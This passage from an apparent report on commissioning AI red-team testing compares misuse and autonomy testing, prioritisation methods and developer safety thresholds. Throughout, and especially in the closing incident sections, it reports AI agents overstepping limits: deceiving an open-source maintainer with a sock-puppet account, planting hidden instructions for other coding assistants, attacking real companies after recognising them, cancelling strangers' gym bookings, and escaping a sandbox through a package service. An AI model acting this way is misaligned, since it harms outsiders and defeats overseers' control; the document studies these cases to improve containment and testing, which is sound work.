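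Most of the 19 belong to one episode. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real project. The agent had found the project because its name matched a keyword from the exercise. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

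The episode shows that Mythos 5 can keep up a deceptive campaign for more than a day and adapt when someone exposes it, but not that the model can succeed at one. Sol's attack also failed, because of a technical detail, but iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that by then Sol had opened accounts with six internet services and got past four CAPTCHAs.

The runs are weaker evidence on AISI's original question because, in some of them, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the scope. A low score in those runs could reflect the prompt as much as the model's skill.

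The runs show that a model can deceive real people without anyone telling it to. The misconfigured prompts only partly explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of scope even with the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. How often this happens is much less clear. The Hacker News rightly calls the tally of 17 unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 against 2 by Sol "a count, not a rate". Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. Sol's two actions both came from one of its 35 runs, or 3%. By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a gap at least that wide only about 2% of the time, but the test assumes independent runs under the same conditions. AISI has not established that the conditions matched, and the runs were not fully independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions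 online that later agents found and used.

The agents' instructions also matter. AISI says it did not specifically tell them to avoid social engineering or exploiting their open internet access. The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, which draws on Reuters, reports OpenAI's statement that Sol's two actions were to reach the internet in ways the main prompt prohibited. Both accounts could be true if the prompt banned some routes and didn't mention others. Breaking a stated rule is stronger evidence of a bad tendency than exploiting a gap in the rules, so a client would want the exact prompt for every run.

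Experts interpret the same runs differently. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, stresses that agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. The later simulation supports Hobbhahn's view. All eight models had a hacking task, but their rates of attempted delivery ranged from 0% to 60%, so the order to hack can't be the whole explanation.

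Mitchell's point about human decisions still holds, though. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident with a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" added to the model's summary of its work. Nobody had written anything like that in July. With the section added, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs instead of all 25.

The runs did not test whether the classifiers would have stopped the attacks, because AISI had switched them off. They also provide little evidence about whether the agents could escape a sandbox, since none tried. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* classes the case as a failure of authorisation, which is a different problem from an escape. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence that they stay in scope. They shared 44 runs, about nine each, and a model that goes out of scope in 10%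 of runs would still have a 39% chance of nine clean runs (0.9^9).

### Mixed cases

Some failures have both a person and an agent behind them, and a contract that recognises only two neat categories may leave them out.

When hidden instructions hijack an agent, the harm comes from the attacker who wrote them. The fix is to stop the agent from treating material it reads as orders, and to limit what it can do if that fails. These cases therefore belong under the attacker scope. But suppose a photograph sent to the retailer's refund agent contains a hidden request for a £90 refund, and the agent also forges an order record to justify the payment. The contractor should report the forgery under the overreach scope too, because nobody asked for it.

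The attacker may be an AI agent. In July, Mythos 5 planted hidden instructions for other companies' coding assistants to find. For a company testing one of those assistants, this is an ordinary hijacking attempt within the attacker scope, but for Anthropic it is unsafe autonomous behaviour by Mythos 5. The contract should therefore name the system whose conduct it covers.

A vague order can also lead to harm. Holistic AI (2026), a vendor, describes an Australian man who was fourth on the waitlist for a gym class and asked his agent whether it could move him up. The agent found that the booking system let it cancel other people's reservations, and it cancelled the reservation of the person at the top of the list. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this general kind of unsanctioned conduct "genie behavior".

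The agent chose a harmful way to get the man something harmless. Its developer could require confirmation before any irreversible action that affects someone else, and the gym should repair its booking system. The overreach scope should cover this case, with tasks phrased as loosely as real users phrase them. It should also count harmful actions as failures even when the software permits them. The booking system accepted the cancellation, so a contractor who counted only forbidden actions would have found nothing wrong.

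In the third case, a user gives an agent a broad goal, a payment card and permission to act without asking. If the agent harms someone, the user's carelessness and the agent's choice have both contributed. AISI was in much the same position in July, with a hard goal, an open connection and no real-time monitoring of the runs. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the NCSC, told Scientific American that because humans create agents and give them their tasks, "people have to take responsibility for that".

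The practical fix is to set limits that the user cannot remove, such as a spending cap. The contract should require the contractor to test the loosest settings the product allows. It should also define where carelessness ends and misuse begins, since a request like "get me their customer list, I don't care how" is more than careless. It seems best to base that distinction on what the user typed, because a contractor can't score unstated intentions.

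### What a combined engagement must specify

One engagement can cover both misuse and unsafe autonomous behaviour if testers keep the runs for each separate. In the simplest design, they test the system with and without instructions that ask for the harm, each with the safeguards on and off.

| | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm ordered** | What could an attacker get if the safeguards failed? | Do the safeguards stop an attacker? |
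| **Harm not requested** | What does the model tend to do by itself? | What would users and outsiders experience? |

Suppose a developer buys 400 test runs of a coding agent. In half of them the user orders the agent to break into a forbidden system, and in the other half nobody asks it to. Each half is split evenly between runs with and without safeguards. When ordered to, the agent breaks in during 80 of 100 runs without safeguards and 4 of 100 with them. When not asked, it does so in 10 of 100 without safeguards and 9 of 100 with them. The safeguards greatly reduce misuse but barely affect overreach, perhaps because they screen users' requests but not the agent's commands. The developer can see from the separate results that it needs to address overreach, which it could not learn from a pooled figure of 103 break-ins in 400 runs.

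The contract should require the contractor to assign each run to one of the four groups before the run starts. All four groups should use the same scope wording, except in extra runs that test the effect of changing it. The contractor should show in advance that a permitted solution exists, unless the run is meant to lack one. AISI has added checks of this kind since July. Each run should start in a clean environment, where the agent cannot find anything earlier agents left behind. Otherwise the results will not be independent.

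Containment has to be equally strong in every group, because an agent with an innocent task may still attack someone. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, calls for limited permissions, credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute now monitors evaluations as they run. If a monitor blocks an action, the contractor should still count it as an attempt, since otherwise better containment would make the model look better behaved. The agent shouldn't be able to see the monitor.

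Capability runs will still produce unexpected behaviour, so the contractor should search every run for harmful actions the agent was not asked to take. It should report how many of the runs contained such actions, with the prompt and settings, and treat any finding as a reason for a dedicated propensity test. That test needs money held back from the main budget and access to full records of the agent's actions and reasoning. These records can contain personal details or working attacks. For the July incident, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts while a larger group worked from redacted copies.

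## How do testing programmes decide what to test first?

Testing thoroughly for both misuse and unsafe autonomous behaviour can take more days than a client has before a launch, so the client has to postpone, shorten or drop some tests. Clients can choose what to test first by scoring each danger or by tracing how a harm would come about. Frontier labs have also written thresholds into their safety policies, and European rules name certain risks. The release date can affect the choice more than any of these.

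### Scoring severity and likelihood

The simplest procedure is to score each danger for severity and likelihood, multiply the two scores and test the dangers with the highest results first. The clothing retailer with the refund agent might use scales from 1 to 5. If it scores fraud by prompt injection 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity, and unprompted overreach 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity, the two dangers tie at 8.

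That tie means very little, because a severity of 4 could stand for losses ten or a hundred times as large as a severity of 2, but multiplying the scores counts them as only twice as large. The scores also don't measure how much the retailer would learn from testing. If it already knows that its agent obeys instructions hidden in photographs, that danger gets a high score, but another week of attacks would reveal little, so the retailer should fix the flaw and spend the week on something else.

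Scales work better when each level describes something a tester could observe, because a contractor can design a test for it, which is hard to do for a label like "severity 4". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of twelve AI developers, quotes Microsoft's scale for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. At the low level, a model refuses questions about such weapons or repeats public information. At the medium level, it gives some help to a person with PhD-level training who wants to develop a known threat. At the high level, it meaningfully helps someone with a science degree develop a known threat, or an expert develop a new one. At the critical level, it makes a known weapon much easier to develop for a person with little skill, or helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one.

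### Tracing the route to a harm

Threat modelling can also show which tests matter most. The team lists the steps that lead to a harm and looks for those where the model would make a difference. For example, a fraudster who wants money from the retailer's agent has to get an instruction to it, get it to comply, and receive the refund. If the payment software only refunds the card used for the purchase, a thief with somebody else's order number gains nothing, whatever the agent does, so tests of that route can wait. A dishonest customer who seeks a refund on a coat she has kept would still receive the money on her own card, so the retailer should test that route first.

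Google DeepMind uses this kind of analysis to set the thresholds in its safety framework. It identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then works out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. Meta's framework breaks down biological and chemical risk by the type of weapon and the people who want it. For known weapons of medium impact, it describes one scenario in which small groups with low or moderate skill learn enough to succeed at complex scientific work, and another in which such groups can consistently carry out the laboratory procedures. Expert questioning may be enough to test for the first, but the second needs a laboratory trial, so the client can also use the threat model to see which tests will be expensive.

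The method misses unforeseen routes, so it makes sense to leave some days for testers to explore without a diagram. Before July 2026, for example, few people would have drawn a route in which an agent picks a stranger's software project because the project's name matches a keyword in the agent's task.

### Thresholds in developers' safety policies

A capability threshold is a level of skill at which a developer has promised to act, for instance by adding safeguards or holding back a release. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it reviewed. A programme can use these thresholds to order its tests. It can first run a quick test to estimate roughly how far a new model is from the threshold, then save slow tests, such as an uplift trial, for models that come close. The quick test has to be sensitive enough to give early warning, because safeguards can take months to build.

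OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. Contractors therefore need to start testing for Critical capabilities before the model is finished.

Developers revise these policies, so the comparison below describes the versions that METR examined in December 2025.

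| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | Preparedness Framework 2 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 |
| Misuse risks | CBRN weapons; cyber operations | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity | CBRN weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation |
| Risks related to autonomy | Autonomous AI research and development | AI self-improvement | Machine-learning research and development; misalignment |
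| Who gets help at the lower weapons threshold | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Baseline stated in that threshold | None | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |

The biological thresholds are specific enough to test. OpenAI's wording almost describes an uplift trial with the tools of 2021 as the baseline. Testers would not run such a trial on a dangerous task, so they need a harmless one that requires similar skills.

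These baselines matter most when models improve in small steps. Suppose each of five successive models raises a novice's chance of success by three percentage points. None looks alarming compared with its predecessor, but the fifth adds 15 points compared with having no model. The fixed baselines of OpenAI and Google DeepMind would reveal this rise. Meta instead asks how far its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. If a rival already offers an equally skilled model, Meta could argue that its own adds nothing unique. Two developers with equally dangerous models might then disagree about whether either had crossed a threshold.

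The policies are much less specific about unsafe autonomous behaviour. Thresholds for AI research and self-improvement concern what a model can do, not whether it exceeds its instructions, so they would not have picked up the behaviour AISI saw in July 2026. Of these three developers, only Google DeepMind had separate thresholds for misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Even a misalignment threshold may measure only whether a model has the skills to cause trouble, not how often it would do so.

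The pattern holds across the industry. By a count of METR's table, eleven of the twelve policies cover chemical or biological weapons and eight cover some form of autonomy, but only three (Google DeepMind's, Naver's and xAI's) mention misalignment or loss of control. A developer that commissions tests to check its own thresholds will mostly be buying capability tests.

How well a threshold works also depends on how hard testers try to draw out what the model can do. METR found that seven policies commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities. Magic and xAI set thresholds without that commitment, and both rely heavily on benchmark scores. Benchmarks are quick to run and their results are hard to dispute afterwards, but a dangerous model could score just below the threshold if testers put in too little effort.

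### Risks named in law

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess systemic risks, roughly those serious enough to affect the Union as a whole. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can comply. Its signatories must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control covers much of what testers treat as unsafe autonomous behaviour, so a developer that signs the Code must assess autonomy even if its own policy leaves it out.

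The Code also affects the kind of test developers run. Signatories must divide each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must define the tiers by capability and may also use propensity. A developer could therefore meet this requirement for loss of control with capability tests alone, which seems a mistake given what happened in the summer of 2026.

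California's Senate Bill 53 takes a lighter approach. It requires large developers to publish a framework and define thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the thresholds. Developers can therefore adjust quickly as models change, but they can also set a threshold that their next model is unlikely to reach.

Fixed lists have the opposite fault, because they change slowly and reflect the influence of the people who negotiated them. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* summarises an investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which accused large technology companies of weakening the Code. According to the groups, model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while some 350 organisations from civil society, universities and European business had less access. The Commission maintains that everyone had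 an equal chance to take part. The dispute is a reason for a client to treat a legal list as the minimum, though it doesn't show that lobbying put any particular risk on the list or kept one off it.

### The release date

A typical pre-release engagement lasts 48 to 72 hours, which is long enough for automated simulations but not for laboratory trials. A developer that plans its testing around the launch will therefore tend to test cyber capability well and biological uplift poorly, even if it considers biology the greater danger. It is better to run slow tests between releases on whatever model is available, then use the short period before release to check how much the new model has changed.

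The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes a way to choose between tests when time and money are short. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, researchers at the Commission writing in a personal capacity, borrowed the idea of proportionality from EU law. They first ask whether a test gives enough information about a specific risk, then whether a less demanding test would give about as much. Finally, they weigh the information against the burden of the test.

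For example, a client worried about novices making a virus might consider a written quiz, 150 hours of questioning by experts, or a laboratory trial. The first step rules out the quiz if its scores are a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory. If two quizzes are equally informative, the second step removes the more expensive one. In the last step, the client must still judge whether a trial is worth eight weeks and the use of a laboratory. Mougan and colleagues want researchers to record how informative and how burdensome their tests are, which would give clients something to base that judgement on. The method only compares tests for one risk, so it can't help a client decide whether to spend the money on biology or on loss of control.

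The order should also depend on how long repairs take. Suppose the retailer's contractor starts work on 1 October, a month before the launch. A new filter against hidden instructions takes two days to install, but a hard limit in the payment software takes three weeks. The contractor should then test for payment splitting in the first week, even if testing for hidden-instruction attacks is more valuable, because the retailer could not fix a payment-splitting problem found on 20 October before the launch.

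### What the Commission's tender shows

A programme's budget is some evidence of its priorities. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for technical help with AI safety for its AI Office, which can evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act and ask developers to reduce a risk or restrict a model. The Future of Life Institute gives the total as €9,080,000 in six lots. SamuelK, who works for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, gives a value for each lot in *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (2025).

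| Lot | Reported value | Share of total | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1.8 million | 20% | Help with making or using CBRN weapons |
| 2 | €2 million | 22% | Cyber offence, such as finding security holes or scaling up attacks |
| 3 | €1.8 million | 20% | Loss of control over systems that are too autonomous or deceptive |
| 4 | €1.2 million | 13% | Harmful manipulation of people |
| 5 | €1.2 million | 13% | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech |
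| 6 | €1.08 million | 12% | Software for testing models as agents |

These values add up to the published total. A republished text of the official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), confirms the six subjects but gives no amounts, so the split comes only from SamuelK's account. He wrote in July 2025, before the 25 August deadline for bids reported in BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025), so the prices in the signed contracts may differ from his figures.

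The winners of at least two lots have announced their selection. FAR.AI, a research and red-teaming non-profit, leads the work on CBRN weapons with SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which models risk. Their subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). FAR.AI will also red-team models for harmful manipulation as a subcontractor on lot 4. Technopolis Group won the sociotechnical work, according to its announcement, *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026), and lists TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford among its partners.

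How funding for misuse compares with funding for autonomy depends on how the lots are grouped. CBRN weapons and cyber offence together receive €3.8 million, about twice as much as loss of control, but loss of control receives exactly as much as CBRN weapons alone. Manipulation could count as misuse or autonomy, since a person might request it or a model might do it unprompted. The agent software applies to both, although the European Commission has cited one lot, on the safety and security of AI agents, as an example of how it responds to the risks agents pose.

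The lots also pay for work other than testing. Under each of the five risk lots, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to model the risk and set thresholds, builds evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, fits existing public tests into the same scheme, and gives regular briefings. The AI Office can also order services when it needs them, including red teaming and uplift studies. The CBRN work runs for three years on about €600,000 a year for six organisations, which is unlikely to pay for many laboratory trials.

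Equal funding doesn't produce equal knowledge either. SecureBio (2026) will bring existing tests to the project, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US centre CAISI. A team working on loss of control may have fewer finished tests to adapt. If so, it would need more money to reach the same standard, and CBRN testing would be further ahead than the equal budgets suggest.

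The Commission chose the lots before the incidents of 2026, and some of the work will continue until the end of 2028. The EU's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) may therefore be a better guide to current priorities than the tender. It promises greater capacity to evaluate frontier models before release, "including in cybersecurity", but does not itself allocate funding.

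Other budgets are even harder to interpret. For example, Find a Tender records the UK contract with Rethink Priorities as a single lot for cyber and autonomy. Frontier labs probably spend far more on testing than either government but publish very little about how they divide the money.

A small group of advisers may also shape several programmes at once. SaferAI won a contract worth about £64,000 for the UK government's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*, and now helps the European Commission model CBRN risks. Technopolis helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice before it won its testing work. Such experience is useful, but it makes agreement between the UK and the EU about what to test weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

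### A calculation for the retailer's agent

The retailer can avoid some of the problems with severity scores by estimating what a day of testing is worth. It multiplies the yearly probability of a harmful incident by the loss it would cause, the chance that testers find the fault behind it, and the chance that the retailer then fixes that fault. It then divides the result by the number of tester-days. The figures below are invented.

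| | Injection fraud | Unprompted overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Loss | £200,000 | £2 million |
| Chance of finding the fault | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Chance of fixing it | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Tester-days | 8 | 12 |
| Value per tester-day | £5,400 | £1,500 |

The £2 million might come from 20,000 unauthorised refunds of £100 each, made by the agent during the Christmas rush before anyone notices. Overreach has the higher expected loss (probability multiplied by loss), at £100,000 a year against £60,000 for fraud. But a day of testing for fraud is worth more than three times as much as a day of testing for overreach, because testers are more likely to find the fault, the retailer is more likely to fix it, and the work takes less time.

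The result depends heavily on the probability of overreach. With the other figures unchanged, each day of overreach testing is worth £30,000 times that probability, so the order reverses once the probability exceeds 0.18. The retailer has very little evidence about whether the true probability is 0.05 or 0.2.

Average values per day can mislead, because the early days of a test usually find more than the later ones. Suppose the first four days of fraud testing give a 0.6 chance of finding the fault, and another four raise it to 0.8. The early days are then worth £8,100 each and the later ones £2,700. If the first four days on overreach give a 0.2 chance and the remaining eight raise it to 0.3, those days are worth £3,000 and £750 each. The retailer should therefore spend four days on fraud, then four on overreach, and then go back to fraud. If a tester-day costs £1,000, the last eight days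 on overreach aren't worth buying. So even a client that is quite sure which danger comes first has good reason to spend a few days on the other.

The formula also gives no value to finding a fault that nobody can fix, but the finding is still useful if the client can respond in another way. The retailer could launch the agent without its refund tool, and a frontier lab could withhold a model. If the retailer is certain to act on a finding about overreach, the 0.6 becomes 1 and the value rises from £1,500 to £2,500 a day, ignoring the cost of doing without the tool. Some actions make testing less necessary. A hard limit in the payment software would reduce losses from both fraud and overreach, and if it is cheap, the retailer should install it before paying for tests of either.

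### Irreversible harm and unknown probabilities

A 30% chance of losing £200,000 and a 0.3% chance of losing £20 million have the same expected loss, £60,000, but a retailer worth £10 million would survive only the first loss. The retailer can recover some mistaken refunds or insure against them, but it can't recall customers' home addresses once a thief has published them. It seems sensible to set aside some testing days for outcomes the client couldn't undo, and to rank the remaining tests by value per day.

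The calculation also counts only the client's own losses. If the agent wrongly refuses refunds, customers lose money and the retailer may save it. For a frontier lab, the difference between its own losses and the total could be enormous, because the victims of a biological attack would mostly not be its customers. Testing that seems a poor investment for the developer can be well worth its cost to everyone else, which is a good argument for governments to pay for some of it or require it.

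Nobody knows very precisely how likely the worst cases are. Suppose the retailer thinks the yearly chance of serious overreach could be 0.005, 0.05 or 0.3, all equally likely. A day of testing would then be worth £150, £1,500 or £9,000. The average is £3,550, still below the £5,400 for fraud. But the range is so wide that two days spent narrowing it could be more useful than two more days on fraud. If the agent splits payments in 30 of 300 pilot runs, the retailer has a strong reason to continue testing for overreach. If it never does, the retailer can lower its estimate for that behaviour, but has learned very little about kinds of overreach the pilot didn't include.

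Even a range of probabilities is hard to defend for CBRN weapons. The safety policies partly avoid this problem by basing their thresholds on what a model could enable, which testers can at least study. Thresholds set this way cannot show whether anyone is likely to try.

### The case for testing misuse first

A rare fault is much more dangerous when someone is looking for it, as fraudsters and hackers already do. A fault that occurs by accident once in a million conversations may cost a company almost nothing, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it a thousand times in an afternoon and sell the method.

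Misuse tests also tend to give clients results they can use. A tester either gets the forbidden refund or doesn't, and the client can repeat the attack after a fix. Fixes can be quick, as OpenAI's were after CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent. Sinha and colleagues gave some indirect support to testing misuse first in 2025, when they played down the risk from autonomous systems. Meta and G42 went further, listing no autonomy risk in the policies METR examined. Both policies list biological and cyber risks, and Meta's also lists chemical risks.

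The argument is stronger for fraud and cybercrime than for biology. There have been few biological attackers, and Hong and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 gave novices no clear benefit. The case for testing biological misuse first therefore depends on the size of the possible harm and the improvement in models since then. People argue for testing autonomy first on the same grounds.

Records from ordinary use would give those who favour testing for misuse first the best reason to change their minds. Their claim that misuse has the more active adversary would be much weaker if companies found that AI agents taking actions nobody had asked for cost them as much as fraudsters did. Evidence that safeguards had become so strong that skilled testers seldom found anything with further attacks would also weaken it.

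### The case for testing autonomy first

A model's bad habits become more dangerous as its skills improve, even if the habits stay the same. An agent that strayed outside its task in 2024 would probably have got stuck, but by the end of 2026 a model could break into a hardened simulated network. Every copy of a model also has the same habits, so a habit that testers overlook could appear at thousands of companies at once.

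Apart from testing, there are fewer checks on unsafe autonomous behaviour than on misuse. Criminals have to get past banks' fraud departments and developers' account bans, and they risk prison. An agent at work already has valid passwords and the trust of the organisation using it, and, according to Irregular, few security tools protect outsiders from it. Problems found late may also be expensive to fix. AISI found that training strongly influences how often models cheat, so the remedy may be more training rather than a patch.

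Programmes that hold this view outright are harder to find. None of METR's twelve policies covers autonomy without also covering misuse. Magic, a developer of coding models, comes closest to an even balance, since two of its four threat models are AI research and autonomous replication (a model copying and sustaining itself). Marius Hobbhahn's comments on AISI's July incident partly support the argument, though he was not discussing how to divide a budget.

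The main objection is that the tests are still poor value. Models may detect that they are being tested, and rates vary greatly with the situation, as Astra's did between OpenAI's tests and AISI's. A client could spend a lot of money and still not know which result applied to its own product. Clients could reasonably decline to buy thousands more runs of a weak test and put some of the money towards better tests, rather than neglect the danger.

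People who put autonomy first should worry less if new models still stay within their limits as they become more capable, in settings they can't distinguish from real work. The low rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in AISI's scenarios suggest this may be happening, but those results are hard to rely on because the models often suspected they were being tested.

### The case for everyday and social harms

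A third view is that both dangers draw attention away from harm that is already happening, such as discrimination, bad advice and insecure code. Cohere's policy covers malware, child sexual exploitation and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. NVIDIA's includes unlawful discrimination at scale. METR notes that both companies emphasise risks in particular areas of use instead of focusing only on catastrophe. Majumdar and colleagues' criticism that red teaming focuses too narrowly on the model also supports this view.

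The retailer's calculation shows how easily such harms can be left out, since it compared only fraud and overreach, the two scopes in the contract. Suppose the agent also refuses valid claims more often when customers write in poor English. Assume a yearly probability of 0.5, a loss of £100,000 in compensation and lost custom, a 0.9 chance that testers find the problem, a 0.8 chance that it is then fixed, and four days of work. Each day would be worth £9,000, more than a day spent on fraud or overreach. These numbers are invented, like the rest, but a danger that nobody lists gets no testing days, even if testers could find it quickly.

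Defenders of the current priorities can argue that everyday harms show up after launch, when customers can complain and regulators can step in, whereas a catastrophe may leave no chance to correct the mistake. Field tests and ordinary audits may also suit everyday harms better than red teaming. But the argument about correcting harms after launch holds only if somebody can notice them and act. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, said in remarks reported by the Future of Life Institute that "most member states are almost broke" and are losing technical experts to companies that pay better. Customers also can't easily complain about discrimination if each of them sees only her own refusal.

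The Commission's tender gives some support to both sides. It allocates €1.2 million to sociotechnical risks, even though they aren't among the four risks the Code requires every signatory to assess, but more than four times as much to weapons, cyber offence and loss of control combined. Better records of harm would help settle whether €1.2 million is too little. If they showed that complaints and routine audits were catching most everyday failures quickly, there would be less reason to move red-team money towards testing for those failures.

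A retailer has good reason to start with fraud and unfair refusals, because it can test for them cheaply and fix much of what it finds. It also has to cap what its agent can spend, since only the developer can retrain the model. Retraining affects every customer, so a frontier lab has a much stronger case than a retailer for testing autonomous behaviour alongside misuse from the start.

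## What happens when a test harms outsiders?

A test that orders an agent to attack something puts outsiders at risk because the agent may attack the wrong target. Bloomberg reported that in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed hacking incidents in security tests that Irregular oversaw. Models that should have been cut off from the internet reached it, and some broke into real organisations. That summer, OpenAI's own tests also led to the attack on Hugging Face. The two cases call for different precautions because Irregular's environment was open by mistake, while OpenAI's agents broke out of theirs.

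### How the Irregular incidents came to light

Nobody noticed the break-ins when they happened. On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching its records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By July 24, it had found three incidents across six runs, all involving Irregular's test environment.

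Anthropic told Irregular what had happened on July 27 and published its account on July 30. Between those dates, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on August 4. Meta confirmed an incident the same week.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a batch that its first search had not scanned. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. Software selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, so this result depends partly on one Claude model's ability to recognise another Claude model's misconduct.

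### An open network and a borrowed name

Irregular had meant to run these tests without internet access. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said at a Bloomberg event that the "isolation guards were not set up as they were intended". Anthropic describes a misunderstanding between the two companies. Its prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and neither company knew this was false.

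In one exercise, the agent's own machine had a direct internet connection. In the others, the agent got online with credentials it found during the exercise, or through the machines it was supposed to attack. An engineer who checked only the agent's starting machine would probably have missed the other two routes.

The other error was that the fictional company in Irregular's malicious-employee exercise shared its name with a real one. Irregular usually checks for this, but the check missed the real company's little-known website. Agents that had made no progress against the simulated company found the real one and attacked it. Irregular says that the incident involved "a few" of its customers, and Claude Opus 4.7 found accounts on the site that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left. Several developers' models may therefore have broken into the same organisation without any of the developers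 noticing.

Only one of Anthropic's four incidents involved the domain name, so a better name would not have prevented the other three, but the error is easy to avoid. Irregular now plans to recheck names before each run, since people keep registering new domains. A contractor could also buy the domain, or use an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it. The reserved ending is safer, but it may also give the model evidence that it is in a test.

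### What the models did when a target looked real

Anthropic's incidents all began as capture-the-flag exercises, and the prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the hidden text, or flag. Test networks are deliberately realistic, so a convincing website is weak evidence that a target is real. A model told that there is no internet access also has some reason to conclude that the testers built the website. This explains how the attacks began, but it doesn't fully explain why they continued.

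| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | Harm to outsiders | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one run | The agent accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | It gained administrator access to a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | It hardly considered the possibility |
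| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | The agent couldn't find the flag in the simulated company | It took credentials and user data from the real company, and deleted a user account in one run | It recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5, one run | The agent decided to attack through a public library of Python software | Fifteen outside systems ran its malicious package, and it got into a security company's live database | It considered that the internet might be real, then argued itself out of the idea |
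| Internal research model, one run | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It eventually recognised a real company and stopped |

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped by itself. Later experiments made this look more like luck. When researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

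The model was much more willing to stop when it had a legitimate way out. In another replay, the instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times before and during its attack. A working exit command takes almost no effort to add and might have prevented both incidents.

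Mythos 5's behaviour is the hardest to excuse because the model could evidently recognise a real system but seldom did so while it had a task to finish. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from its run, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in its written reasoning in about 1% of its actions.

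Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on whether it had permission than on whether the target seemed real. It acted against the real website in about 69% of replays, and evidence that the company had existed for years made no difference. A banner on the site forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read data and changed nothing. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

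The instruction also worked better when the model had read it recently. A reminder that only named systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it was three turns old. The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so a single line about scope at the start of the prompt offers little protection.

### How the attack on Hugging Face differed

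OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test environment that was meant to be sealed, except that agents could fetch software packages through Artifactory, an internal service with its own internet connection. OpenAI had tested the environment, but agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used the service to get online and leave messages for one another. Checking the settings would have exposed Irregular's error, but it would not have been enough here.

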